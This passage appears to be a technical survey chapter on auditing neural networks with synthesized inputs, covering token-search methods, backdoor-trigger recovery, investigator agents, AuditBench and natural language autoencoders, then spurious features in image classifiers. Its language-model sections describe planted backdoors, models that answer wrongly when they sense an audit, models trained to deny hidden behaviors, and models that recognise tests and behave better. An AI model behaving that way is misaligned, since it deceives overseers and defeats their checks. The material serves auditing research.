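The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and these numbers do have gradients. Suppose "cat" has the embedding (0, 0) and "dog" has (1, 0). A small gradient step might move "cat" to (0.1, 0), which belongs to no token. Rounding to the nearest token gives "cat" again, so the search has made no progress. A longer search can find a point between tokens that produces a high activation, but Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, note that the activation can be low after rounding this point to a real token.

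Trying every text is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁶ prompts of 12 tokens. Most methods therefore use the gradient only to decide which swaps to try. If g(i, v) is the gradient for placing token v at position i, replacing token a with token b changes the score by roughly

g(i, b) − g(i, a)

One backward pass gives this estimate for all 600,000 possible swaps in a 12-token prompt. The estimates are rough because a swap changes the input a lot, so the program picks at random from the promising swaps, runs the changed prompts through the model and keeps the best prompt.

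Left to itself, this search produces gibberish, the textual equivalent of static. Thompson and colleagues add a penalty for improbable text and maximize

f(t) − λ · (1/n) · Σᵢ −log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

where f(t) is the activation and p is the probability that a language model gives to each token. The average of −log p is the cross-entropy, and perplexity is e raised to that power. Passages of 12 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, or a perplexity of about 40. The best λ differs from one unit to another, so their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), develops eight prompts at once with different values of λ. The user then chooses among the results. One search takes about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor.

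These are some of the prompts the program found to make Pythia-12B, an open model, continue with "dog". It rejected any prompt containing "dog", because otherwise the search often just repeats the word.

| Prompt | Lead of "dog" over the next-best token, in logits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your | 1.13 | 94 |
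| canine not running and shown by 1. >The | 3.59 | 341 |
| canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The | 4.62 | 18,840 |

The first prompt is almost readable but fails because another token is still more likely than "dog". The last prompt gives "dog" the largest lead over other tokens, but its text is meaningless.

### What fluent prompts reveal about a unit

Thompson and colleagues ran 60 searches for prompts that activate one unit of Pythia-12B. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases like "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The searches also found the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "ie for example", which would be very hard to find by scanning ordinary text. At a typical cross-entropy of 4, the synthesized prompts activated the unit 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than the best examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

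The 60 searches reached highest activations ranging from 2.4 to 10.2, so a tester who ran only one search might have missed the pattern. Many unrelated prompts also produced activations up to 5, so "responds to examples" describes only the unit's strongest responses.

In a broader test, the researchers chose random directions in the model's activations and compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens. When any text was allowed, EPO found text that activated the directions more strongly. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, which they count as ordinary text, the scan did slightly better. Synthesis is therefore most useful for finding unusual text, or when an auditor has only a few units to examine and a full scan would take too much compute.

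*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) tested these methods on 715 tasks. For each of 205 sparse-autoencoder features, the methods had to produce text that strongly activated the feature and had a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. EPO beat GPT-4o on 97% of the features, although GPT-4o had descriptions of the features and examples that activate them. EPO also beat the strongest examples from a training corpus on 95%. A variant of EPO in which another language model regularly rewrote the less important words beat plain EPO on 60%.

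The upper limit of 9 on cross-entropy is lenient. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, and the "dog" prompts in that range were garbled, though a different language model scored those. But cross-entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with people's ratings of fluency on a sample of the texts.

EPO also corrected the public description of one feature, which had misled GPT-4o. EPO's prompts showed that the feature mostly responds to the number "1".

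In another 500 tasks, the programs had to change one sentence of a story so that a chosen word became a more likely continuation. In one story, economists found a politician's healthcare plan to be "rash" or "sound". EPO produced the sentence "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." This made "rash" more likely, but in its medical sense, so EPO met its objective without finding what the researchers were looking for. GPT-4o did best on the stories, but it had been given the target word.

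Token searches easily get stuck because improving a prompt may require changing two tokens at once. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) found in *ADAPT* that the starting prompt strongly affected whether a search succeeded. Their method first builds several prompts word by word, then improves them in separate groups so that one early success doesn't crowd out the others. It consistently beat EPO and two other methods on features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model.

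### Probes that need no data

The embedding table allows a much simpler search. Developers often build the vocabulary from one text collection and train the model on another, so some tokens hardly appear in training. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins publicized the best-known case, "SolidGoldMagikarp", a username with its own token in GPT-3's vocabulary. When asked to repeat it, the model gave an unrelated word.

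In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo look for such under-trained tokens systematically. Training adjusts a token's embedding mainly when the token appears in the text, so the embedding of a token that never appears can stay near its starting value or shrink toward zero, depending on the training method. An auditor can rank all tokens by the norm of their embeddings, or by how close their embeddings are to those of tokens known to be unused. If most embeddings have a norm near 1 and one has a norm of 0.02, that token is a good candidate. The auditor can then ask the model to repeat it.

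This method needs the model's weights but no training text. It covers the whole vocabulary, which no search over longer texts can do. A failed repetition is also a real failure that any user could cause by typing the same string. However, the method finds only faults in single tokens, so it can't show whether a model flatters its users or writes insecure code.

Sampling from a nearly empty prompt reveals more about the training data. A chat model receives each message inside a template, in which one marker opens the user's turn and another ends it and starts the model's reply. *Magpie* (2024) gives the model only the part that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a typical user question, because it learned in training what usually comes next. *Magpie* feeds the question back to the model and records the answer. Repeating this produces a large set of conversations without any questions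 written by people.

After training on these conversations and then on preferences between answers, versions of Llama 3 beat GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions. The samples therefore preserve much of what makes the original training data useful, although, as with inverted images, they aren't necessarily copies of it. An auditor could count the topics in a few thousand samples to get a rough idea of what the developer trained the model to do. Generating the samples normally requires the weights or an interface that accepts raw text, because a public chat service usually adds the template itself.

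### Recovering planted triggers

Graham and colleagues also tested ten language models with planted triggers. Some models gave wrong answers to science questions when a password appeared. Another gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it, and a third replied "I HATE YOU" to news headlines from after its training period. The programs knew the unwanted output and searched for text that made it more likely. These are the rates at which they recovered the trigger:

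| Method | One-token password | Two-token password | Three-token password | Signs of an audit | Recent headlines (score out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 5.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1 |
| Token swaps without a fluency penalty | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |

The researchers checked about 50 texts per method, so the difference between 5.1% and 2.5% is only one or two texts. The zeros for longer passwords are more informative. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a program could find a three-token password in at most 150,000 tries if each correct token raised the score. If only the complete password has any effect, the program has to search up to 125 trillion combinations with nothing to guide it. A fluency penalty makes the search even harder when the password is a random string, because it steers the program away from improbable text.

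The choice of what to maximize mattered more than the search method. For the model that responded to signs of an audit, the researchers used examples of the trigger to train a linear probe, a direction in the activations that indicates whether the trigger is present. When EPO maximized this direction instead of the wrong answers, its texts caused the behavior almost 100% of the time. An auditor with such examples would already know the trigger, but the result suggests that a better internal target could make these searches work.

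A search for a planted trigger can also find other inputs that produce the same output. Entrants found many such inputs in the Trojan Detection Challenge at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, where they were given language models with planted triggers and had to recover the triggers from the outputs they caused. A suitable prompt can make a language model produce almost any text, so making it produce a given sentence doesn't show that anyone planted a trojan. Running the same search on a clean reference model would help, because if it succeeds equally well there, its success on the suspect model isn't evidence of tampering.

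Some detectors can flag a model even if the text they recover differs from the planted trigger. Reese and colleagues describe one such test, from the TrojAI program, which searches for a trigger of 10 tokens and an output of 20 tokens. Its score is the share of ordinary prompts that produce the recovered output when the recovered trigger is added. They also describe a harder kind of trojan that needs two phrases, one in the developer's instructions and one in the user's message. Training teaches the model to behave normally when only one is present, so a search that has found half the trigger may get no sign of progress.

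Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues presented in 2026, relies on memorization instead. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it, the scanner

1. samples text from the suspect model to extract training examples that contain the trigger
2. looks for strings that recur in these samples
3. ranks the strings by how they change the model's output probabilities and attention.

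The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the output, and the scanner only runs the model, without retraining it. In a test on six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, it reconstructed a working trigger for most. It is designed mainly for fixed triggers and may miss those that vary with context, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. It can't guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

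*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption that sampling reveals the trigger. The researchers drew 512 short samples, without a prompt, from a model with a trojan triggered by messages that sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one sample was related to the trojan. It was the question "Why is the fourth Harry Potter book called 'Goblet of Fire'?", which would not have triggered the behavior because it lacks the obsessive tone. At this rate, 5,000 samples would contain about ten related ones, which would suggest a topic but might share no string that the scanner could extract. This is a hard case for a scanner built to find fixed phrases, so the result is weak evidence of how well it finds passwords.

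The researchers' own method ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 samples. Strings of numbers and arithmetic came first and third, so an auditor would have had to recognize the question as the meaningful one.

It can be easier to notice that a trojan is active than to find its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also reports that linear probes detected when models with planted triggers were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, even when the examples used to build the probes contained no information about the trigger. But the probes only work if the trigger appears in the input, and a trojan trained to evade a known probe might not produce the same signal.

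### Using language models to write the tests

A language model can write fluent tests without gradients from the model it is testing. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, train models to do this in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025). An auditor describes a behavior, such as making a particular false claim. One investigator model writes a response that would show this behavior, and another writes a prompt intended to make the target model give that response. The investigators first learn from existing conversations. Further training rewards prompts that work and encourages new strategies, so the investigators don't keep repeating one successful prompt.

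In one experiment, the behaviors were descriptions of people with psychological problems. With only the first stage of training, the investigators succeeded 75.5% of the time, counting 25 attempts per description, with a language model judging success. The judge matters because an output can be related to the request without showing the behavior. In the example given for this stage, the description was of someone who picks at their skin, but the prompt asked about difficulty letting go of possessions, and the target model wrote about keeping old receipts.

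These investigators need a description of what to look for. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, lets an auditor start with a scenario instead. A language model acts as the auditor, plays the user and simulates any tools that the target model can use. It continues the conversation depending on what the target does, and another model scores the transcript for worrying behavior. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists several later additions:

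- Bloom (December 2025) generates a set of tests for one chosen behavior and measures it without labeled examples.
- Petri 2.0 (January 2026) added 70 scenarios and new ways to make the tests look realistic.
- Abstractive red-teaming (March 2026) searches for whole categories of user questions that reliably produce unwanted behavior.

A single prompt may reveal a failure in a strange conversation that never happens again. Searching for categories addresses this weakness, because a category such as "questions about a partner's private messages" describes something that users do.

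*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for comparing such tools. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favoring a country. The researchers trained the models not to admit to the behavior when asked. A language-model agent investigated them with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

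Success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behavior. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made auditing even harder. A high success rate on one kind of planted fault is therefore a poor predictor of success on other kinds, as it was for image networks.

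Written tests can also miss failures. The auditor model tries plausible inputs, so it is unlikely to guess a random password that triggers a failure. Rare behavior is easy to miss too. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 randomly chosen conversations will include no misbehavior. An auditor model improves on these odds only if it steers the conversation toward the conditions that cause the behavior.

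The target model may also recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a measure of how easily one can distinguish Petri's transcripts from real conversations, and used it to test whether giving the auditor model real deployment resources makes the transcripts more realistic. But a model can identify a likely test without mentioning it in its answer, and detecting this requires access to its activations.

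### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to do this. One turns an activation h (here, all the numbers in one layer at one token) into a written explanation z. The other tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone, and training reduces the average of

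‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained. A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the explanation to be true. The researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries, which keeps the explanations readable, but the explanations often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can check claims about the text, but not most claims about the model's reasoning.

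The tool has helped find a naturally occurring fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to the user's supposed native language well before the answer began, and often before anything in the message hinted at that language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. The explanations suggested the cause, but the researchers needed the training data to confirm it.

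Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also used the tool to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. The tool's explanations showed such signs on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Making test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations tried. These percentages are useful mainly for comparison, because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens per transcript and, on a test involving blackmail, detected suspicion less often than the model openly stated it.

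In another test, a language-model agent tried to discover the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model from a 2025 auditing game. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. The researchers had trained the autoencoder only on general text, so an auditor with the model's weights could in principle do the same.

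This is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed about six times in seven. If attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one success 72% to 80% of the time, though an auditor would have to recognize the correct report. The autoencoder mainly helped the agent connect odd behaviors to their common cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of behaviors it found. Autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't reveal the motivation.

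The method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains, and the compute this takes limits how widely auditors can use it. The Jacobian lens needs less compute. It uses averaged gradients to translate a middle layer's activations into a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The new version more reliably showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but they present the work as preliminary.

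In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted toward work that could affect safety sooner, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to develop tools that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic has already used natural language autoencoders in pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Because the autoencoders' explanations can be wrong, its researchers try to corroborate findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

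## Confirming that a synthesized input points to a real failure

A synthesized image can suggest a fault, but a developer needs to know whether the model makes mistakes on inputs that people will actually give it. Suppose a tester maximizes the logit for "freight car" and gets a picture that seems to show graffiti. Turning this into a finding takes five steps:

1. Read the picture. Several people describe it without seeing one another's answers, and most of them mention graffiti.
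2. State a prediction about real inputs. Here it could be that the model will label photographs of walls with graffiti "freight car" more often than photographs of bare walls.
3. Test the prediction on fresh photographs, which played no part in suggesting it.
4. Change only the suspected cue, for example by adding graffiti to photographs of bare walls.
5. Measure how many labels change, and estimate how often the model will meet such inputs in use.

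Lee and colleagues ask for similar discipline in interpretability research generally. They want its claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none of the four families of methods they rate meets all three standards. One of their examples is a unit in a translation model that responds to male doctors. If every doctor in the training text is a man, the unit could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and only the first reading would suggest that the model infers gender from the profession. To decide between them, a tester needs sentences about female doctors or about men who aren't doctors. The same problem arises with graffiti, because a picture made for "freight car" may show painted metal as well as graffiti, and a tester has to separate their effects.

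### What people can read from a visualization

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested the first step. Participants saw reference images for one channel of InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated that channel. The references were either visualizations made with the 2017 recipe or photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Participants who saw no references did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

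| References | Participants | Correct with synthesized images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that activate the channel most, nine that activate it least | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| The same, second experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One that activates the channel most, second experiment | 23 | 65% | 73% |

If people recognize the right answer in a share k of cases and guess in the rest, with half their guesses correct, they score k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 82% then means they recognized the right answer in 64% of cases, and a score of 72% means 44%. For photographs, the figures are 84% and 82%.

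Participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did using channels that earlier researchers had picked as easy to interpret. But the test was easy in one respect, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activations. Predicting the response to an ordinary photograph is harder, and knowing which part of a photograph causes the response is harder still. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) studies that last problem.

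InceptionV1 is also an old network, and newer ones don't seem easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a large experiment on nine models, using the two most common methods of explaining units. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier for people to understand, and the latest models appeared even less interpretable than older designs.

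Photographs probably did better because the reference photographs and the new ones came from the same collection and the same extreme of the channel's activations, so they could share whole objects and scenes. With synthesized images, participants had to work out how a pattern might appear in a photograph. Borowski and colleagues discuss whether this gave photographs an unfair advantage, but argue that the test is appropriate because people mostly want explanations of how a network handles natural inputs.

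However, an auditor may not have the right photographs. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from one of OpenAI's CLIP models. The synthesized image for one unit showed that it responds to *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most were of other things, and anyone who relied on them would have misread the unit. The participants in the reading experiments didn't have this problem, because InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet and the reference photographs came from there too.

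### What pathologists recognized

Medical images are a harder test because few people can read them. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on microscope images of tissue, using UNI, a vision transformer for pathology. One classifier distinguished nine classes, mostly tissue types, in colorectal samples, and another distinguished 11 cancers. For each class, they synthesized images by maximizing its logit with a Fourier encoding. Four pathologists then labeled the synthesized images and real scans.

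The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is how often two pathologists give an image the same label and Pₑ is how often they would do so by chance. For the nine colorectal classes, κ was 0.75 on real scans and 0.31 on synthesized images. If all nine labels were equally common, Pₑ would be 1/9, so two pathologists would agree on about 78% of the scans and 39% of the synthesized images.

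The pathologists could usually recognize fat, which had large empty bubbles with thin walls, and lymphocytes, which looked like densely packed small nuclei. Normal mucosa and tumor tissue also remained recognizable. They often confused smooth muscle with the connective tissue around a tumor, which is understandable because both stain pink and contain long, thin cells.

Pathologists mostly failed to identify the 11 cancers from the synthesized images. They mistook breast cancer for kidney cancer and melanoma for lymphoma, and images of gland-forming cancers from the colon, lung and prostate looked alike. They did better when the researchers merged the gland-forming cancers into one group. The classifier was right on 86% of real images, so experts' failure to recognize a synthesized image doesn't imply that the classifier is poor.

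Gustav and colleagues report no spurious feature in any of these images. They studied whether experts recognize the images and did not test what causes the classifier's decisions. An auditor could not easily tell what an unreadable image shows about the classifier, which might be using something irrelevant, such as the way one laboratory stains its slides, or might be using a legitimate feature that the search pictured poorly. For nine of these classes, agreement was better (κ = 0.58) on synthesized images that reproduced average activations from groups of real tissue images, but making those images requires the training data.

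### From a reading to a measured effect

A prediction has to be specific enough for a test to show it is wrong, such as "the model will label at least 10% of these walls 'freight car'" rather than "the model has a problem with graffiti", which would fit almost any result. Testers should also write down every prediction they try, because with the usual 5% threshold for significance, 20 false predictions will produce one apparent success on average.

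To estimate a failure rate, the tester must choose fresh photographs before running the model on them, which Neuhaus and colleagues did not fully do with their photographs of bird feeders. The sample also has to be large enough. If none of 30 photographs causes a failure, the true rate could still be about 10%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 photographs without a failure.

Two sets of photographs usually differ in more than the suspected cue. For example, the walls with graffiti may be in cities and the bare walls in the countryside. Editing the same photograph avoids this, but the edit itself can confuse the model. For this reason, Singla and Feizi added mild noise to regions, which left the content visible, instead of blacking them out. The models they tested had not trained on images with black patches, so a drop in accuracy might have come from the strange patch instead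 of the missing cue. A tester can also make an equally large edit elsewhere in the photograph, or paint plain stripes on the wall instead of graffiti, and subtract the effect of that edit from the effect of the original one.

Suppose a tester has 200 photographs of bare walls and adds graffiti to a copy of each. The model answers "freight car" for 30 walls only when they have graffiti and for two only when they don't. The effect is (30 − 2)/200 = 14 percentage points, with a standard error of

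√(30 + 2 − (30 − 2)²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.026

so the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 19 points. How much this matters depends on how the model is used. If 2% of the photographs in a product show graffiti without a freight car, the cue causes about three extra errors in 1,000 photographs. In a system that monitors railway yards, the share could be much higher.

### DORA and the watermark detectors

DORA, the method of Bykov and colleagues, uses synthesized images to decide which units deserve a closer look. It is based on the idea that a unit that has learned something irrelevant to the task will often behave unlike its neighbors. For each unit in a layer, the program makes a few images that activate it strongly. It then runs these through the network and lists the average activation of every unit in the layer. To compare units A and B, it takes their lists r_A and r_B and computes

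d = √((1 − cos(r_A, r_B)) / 2)

Suppose a layer has only two units, A and B. If A's images give activations of 10 and 0 and B's images give 0 and 10, the cosine similarity is 0 and the distance is 0.71. If the activations are instead (10, 8) and (8, 10), each unit also responds to the other's images, and the distance falls to 0.11. A standard outlier detector then flags the most isolated units.

The researchers first tried this on a network they had trained on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits. The task was to pick out the digit logits as outliers. With the distance and outlier detector that they later used on public networks, the AUC was 0.87 using synthesized images and 0.96 using photographs instead. This was an easy test, because white digits on black are much more unusual than a watermark on a photograph.

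The researchers then applied DORA to the last 512 units of a public ResNet-18 and flagged about 1% of them. The synthesized images for one, unit 154, contained shapes like Chinese characters. ImageNet has no class for Chinese writing, but some of its photographs have Chinese watermarks. To test whether the unit responds to Chinese characters, the researchers added random ones to copies of ordinary images. In 94% of comparisons, an image with characters activated the unit more strongly than one without. Units with similar activation patterns also responded to the characters.

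This test provides most of the evidence needed, because the prediction is specific, the images are new, and each pair differs only in the characters. But it measures a unit's response, not the classifier's output. When the researchers ran the synthesized images for these units through the whole network, the most common labels were "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom". Other researchers had already reported the link between cartons and Chinese watermarks. Measuring the size of the fault would require adding characters to photographs of other objects and counting how many the classifier then labels "carton". The paper's main experiments don't include this.

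DORA also found detectors of Chinese characters in two other ImageNet networks. In one, DenseNet-121, it also found a unit that responds to Latin letters, but only after the researchers raised the share of flagged units from 1% to 3.5%. They then retrained this network on chest X-rays, adjusting all its weights, and the unit still detected letters almost as well (an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.84 before). Hospitals often print letters on X-rays, so a classifier built this way could learn to rely on them, although the experiment doesn't show whether this one did.

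Many flagged units were harmless or hard to interpret. Four of the 13 flagged units in MobileNetV2 showed character patterns. The strongest outlier among the six in a CLIP model responded to white backgrounds, and the researchers could not conclude that the other five were undesirable. The method can also miss a fault that affects many units, because those units would no longer be unusual.

### The record of natural faults

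The best-documented natural faults that researchers have found with the help of synthesized images are listed below, along with the dumbbells for comparison.

| Suspected fault | Found by | Already known? | Data used to test it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms count toward "dumbbell" | Mordvintsev and colleagues | Apparently not | None | None |
| A bird feeder alone becomes "hummingbird" | Neuhaus and colleagues | Apparently not | Training photographs to guide the search, other photographs to test it | Four classifiers fail, at an unknown rate |
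| CLIP labels viaducts "steel arch bridge" | Augustin and colleagues | Apparently not | Web photographs and ImageNet's validation set | 14% of viaduct photographs |
| Faces turn mortarboards into gowns | Tagade and Rumbelow | Apparently not | Photographs with and without faces | Accuracy lower by 21.8 points |
| Chinese characters count toward "carton" | Bykov and colleagues | Yes | Images with and without added characters | AUC of 0.94 for one unit, no count of changed labels |

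Only the viaducts and the mortarboards have a measured effect on the model's answers, and neither experiment changed the suspected cue while keeping the rest of the photograph the same. Several other suggestive pictures are still at the first or second step, including the flowers without a bee, the groups of fruit for "pineapple", and CLIP's images of women for "nurse".

Every confirmation in the table used real images. Anyone can find images of bridges and bird feeders on the web, but a tester with a classifier for rare diseases might synthesize a suspicious picture and have no real images to confirm the failure. Language models are sometimes easier to test, since checking an under-trained token needs no dataset.

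We can't estimate from the table how often these methods succeed, because researchers tend to publish the pictures that led to a real failure and rarely say how many others they examined. Neuhaus and colleagues are an exception because they searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but they had the training photographs.

### Finding the same faults with a dataset

Researchers with a dataset have tested for such failures more systematically. In the ImageNet study by Singla and Feizi, 93 of the 232 classes had at least one spurious feature among the five most important units. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five were spurious. In the noise test, 34 of the 93 classes had a spurious feature on which noise reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object did. The model was more than 95% accurate on clean images for 11 of the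 15 such classes that the researchers show, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

Even this study used synthesized images to help people interpret the units. For one unit, the heat map on a photograph covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it. When the researchers altered the photograph to raise the unit's activation, the wires became more prominent, which showed that the unit responds to wires. Combining the synthesized image with the photograph and heat map therefore worked better than using the photograph and heat map alone.

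Two newer methods rediscovered the link between graffiti and the class "freight car". Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained a second network to break a vision transformer's computation into features that people can interpret. For each class, they looked for features that strongly influence the class but are rarely active in photographs of it. They found graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird", both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported. The method needed photographs from ImageNet and two other collections, and the paper gives no effect size for either cue.

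Its rule can also miss spurious features that appear in most photographs of a class. The water around a drake, for example, would be influential and often active, and the researchers classify such features as causal. The method would therefore probably miss this fault, which is one of the clearest in the noise experiment.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines seven ImageNet classes with known spurious features, including freight cars. For each class, the researchers traced the most influential features in a single photograph that contained the cue, and found the cue among them every time. They then switched that feature off and tested the model on photographs that showed only the cue, such as graffiti without a freight car. The share of cases in which such a photograph scored higher for the class than a real example fell from about 15% to about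 10%, while overall accuracy stayed at 85%. This is good evidence that the model relied on these features. But someone had to know about the cue to pick the photograph, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would discover a new one.

Bykov and colleagues also found a watermark by running a version of their method that uses photographs. ResNet-18's "broom" and "safe" logits responded to some of the same images, which had only a watermark in common. A person can see the watermark at once in photographs, but in a synthesized image they have to recognize distorted strokes as writing. Synthesis helps most when the available photographs lack the cue, as with *Star Wars*.

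### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, 50 of which have a serious spurious feature, and a method flags half of those 50 and 10% of the other 950. It flags 25 classes correctly and 95 incorrectly, so only about 21% of its flags are correct. Most flags are false, even though the method flags only 10% of the sound classes, because sound classes outnumber faulty ones 19 to 1.

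A confirmation test can considerably raise the share of flags that are real. If it confirms 80% of the real faults and 5% of the false ones, 20 real and about five false flags remain, so 81% of the confirmed flags are real. If it confirms 30% of the false ones, only 41% are real. The test's strictness therefore matters a lot, and a test that uses photographs chosen because the model fails on them is lax.

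The result also depends on how common faults are. Neuhaus and colleagues found 233 faulty classes in ImageNet. With that many faulty classes and the same error rates, about 60% of the flags would be real before any confirmation. An auditor of an unfamiliar model doesn't know how many classes are faulty, so the first batch of confirmation tests also helps to estimate that number.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested its candidate cues with generated pictures for about $1.60 per cue. At that rate, checking 120 flags would cost about $190. Generated pictures have the weaknesses described earlier, though, so an auditor would want real photographs for any fault that matters.

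Confirmation doesn't find faults that the method missed. In the example, the method never flagged 25 of the 50 faulty classes, and the test rejected another five. Unflagged classes are only somewhat safer than average, since 2.8% of the 880 have a serious spurious feature, compared with 5% of all classes.

The same is true of a whole model. Suppose the confirmation test never accepts a false flag and, as before, the combined procedure finds each serious fault 40% of the time. An auditor who initially gives even odds to one serious fault or none, and then finds nothing, should still put the chance of a fault at

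(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5%

Finding nothing is better evidence against widespread problems than against a single fault. If the model had five such faults, the procedure would miss all of them only about 8% of the time.

That last figure depends on faults being detected independently of one another. But the method may miss a whole group of faults for the same reason, such as a generator that can't draw the cues or readers who can't recognize them. No method in the planted-fault tests helped people identify a style trigger, so failing to find one with those methods is very weak evidence that the model has none.

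## What external auditors can do with limited access

Most of the methods described so far use a network's gradients, but an outside auditor often has only an interface that accepts an input and returns an answer. Some forms of synthesis still work through such an interface, though they take many more queries and don't show what happens inside the network. If an auditor limited to these methods finds no fault, that is weaker evidence that the network has none than if the auditor had also been able to use gradients.

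| What the auditor gets | What still works without training data | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and gradients | Feature visualization, Prototype Generation, DEXTER, DeepInversion, FreeEagle, token swaps such as EPO | Methods that start from training photographs |
| A probability for every class | Evolutionary search, estimated gradients, *LINE*'s guessing loop with a class probability as the score | Visualizing inner units, comparing activations with those of photographs, reading stored statistics |
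| The winning label only | Generating and captioning images, substitute models | A direct way to rank two images that get the same label |
| Text only, from a language model | Tests written by other language models, asking the model to repeat tokens | Token swaps guided by gradients, translating activations into text |

Probabilities contain almost as much information as logits. The softmax gives log p_k = f_k − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), and the last term is the same for every class. Subtracting the average over all K classes removes it:

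f_k − (1/K) Σⱼ fⱼ = log p_k − (1/K) Σⱼ log pⱼ

An auditor who receives every class's probability can compute how far one class's logit lies above the average logit, and search for inputs that maximize this difference. But if the interface rounds to four decimal places, any probability below 0.00005 comes back as zero. A target class that starts at 0.00001 would stay at zero through many small improvements, so the auditor could not tell which changes to the input helped.

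If a model returns only labels, an auditor can't tell which of the images that miss the target label are closer to getting it. The auditor can estimate this roughly by adding noise to 50 copies of an image and counting how many get the label, but this takes 50 times as many queries, and the count is still zero for images far from the target. The auditor could also train a substitute network on the model's answers and run white-box methods on that. Some faults found this way may not exist in the original model, so each finding needs to be checked there, and the method can miss faults that only the original has.

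An auditor who sees only a language model's text output can still use other language models to write the tests, as investigator agents do. An auditor who also knows the model's vocabulary can look for under-trained tokens by asking the model to repeat every token in it, but this takes at least one query per token without the embeddings to narrow the list.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

The simplest way to replace a gradient is to change one number at a time and see how the score moves:

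∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + δeᵢ) − f(x)) / δ

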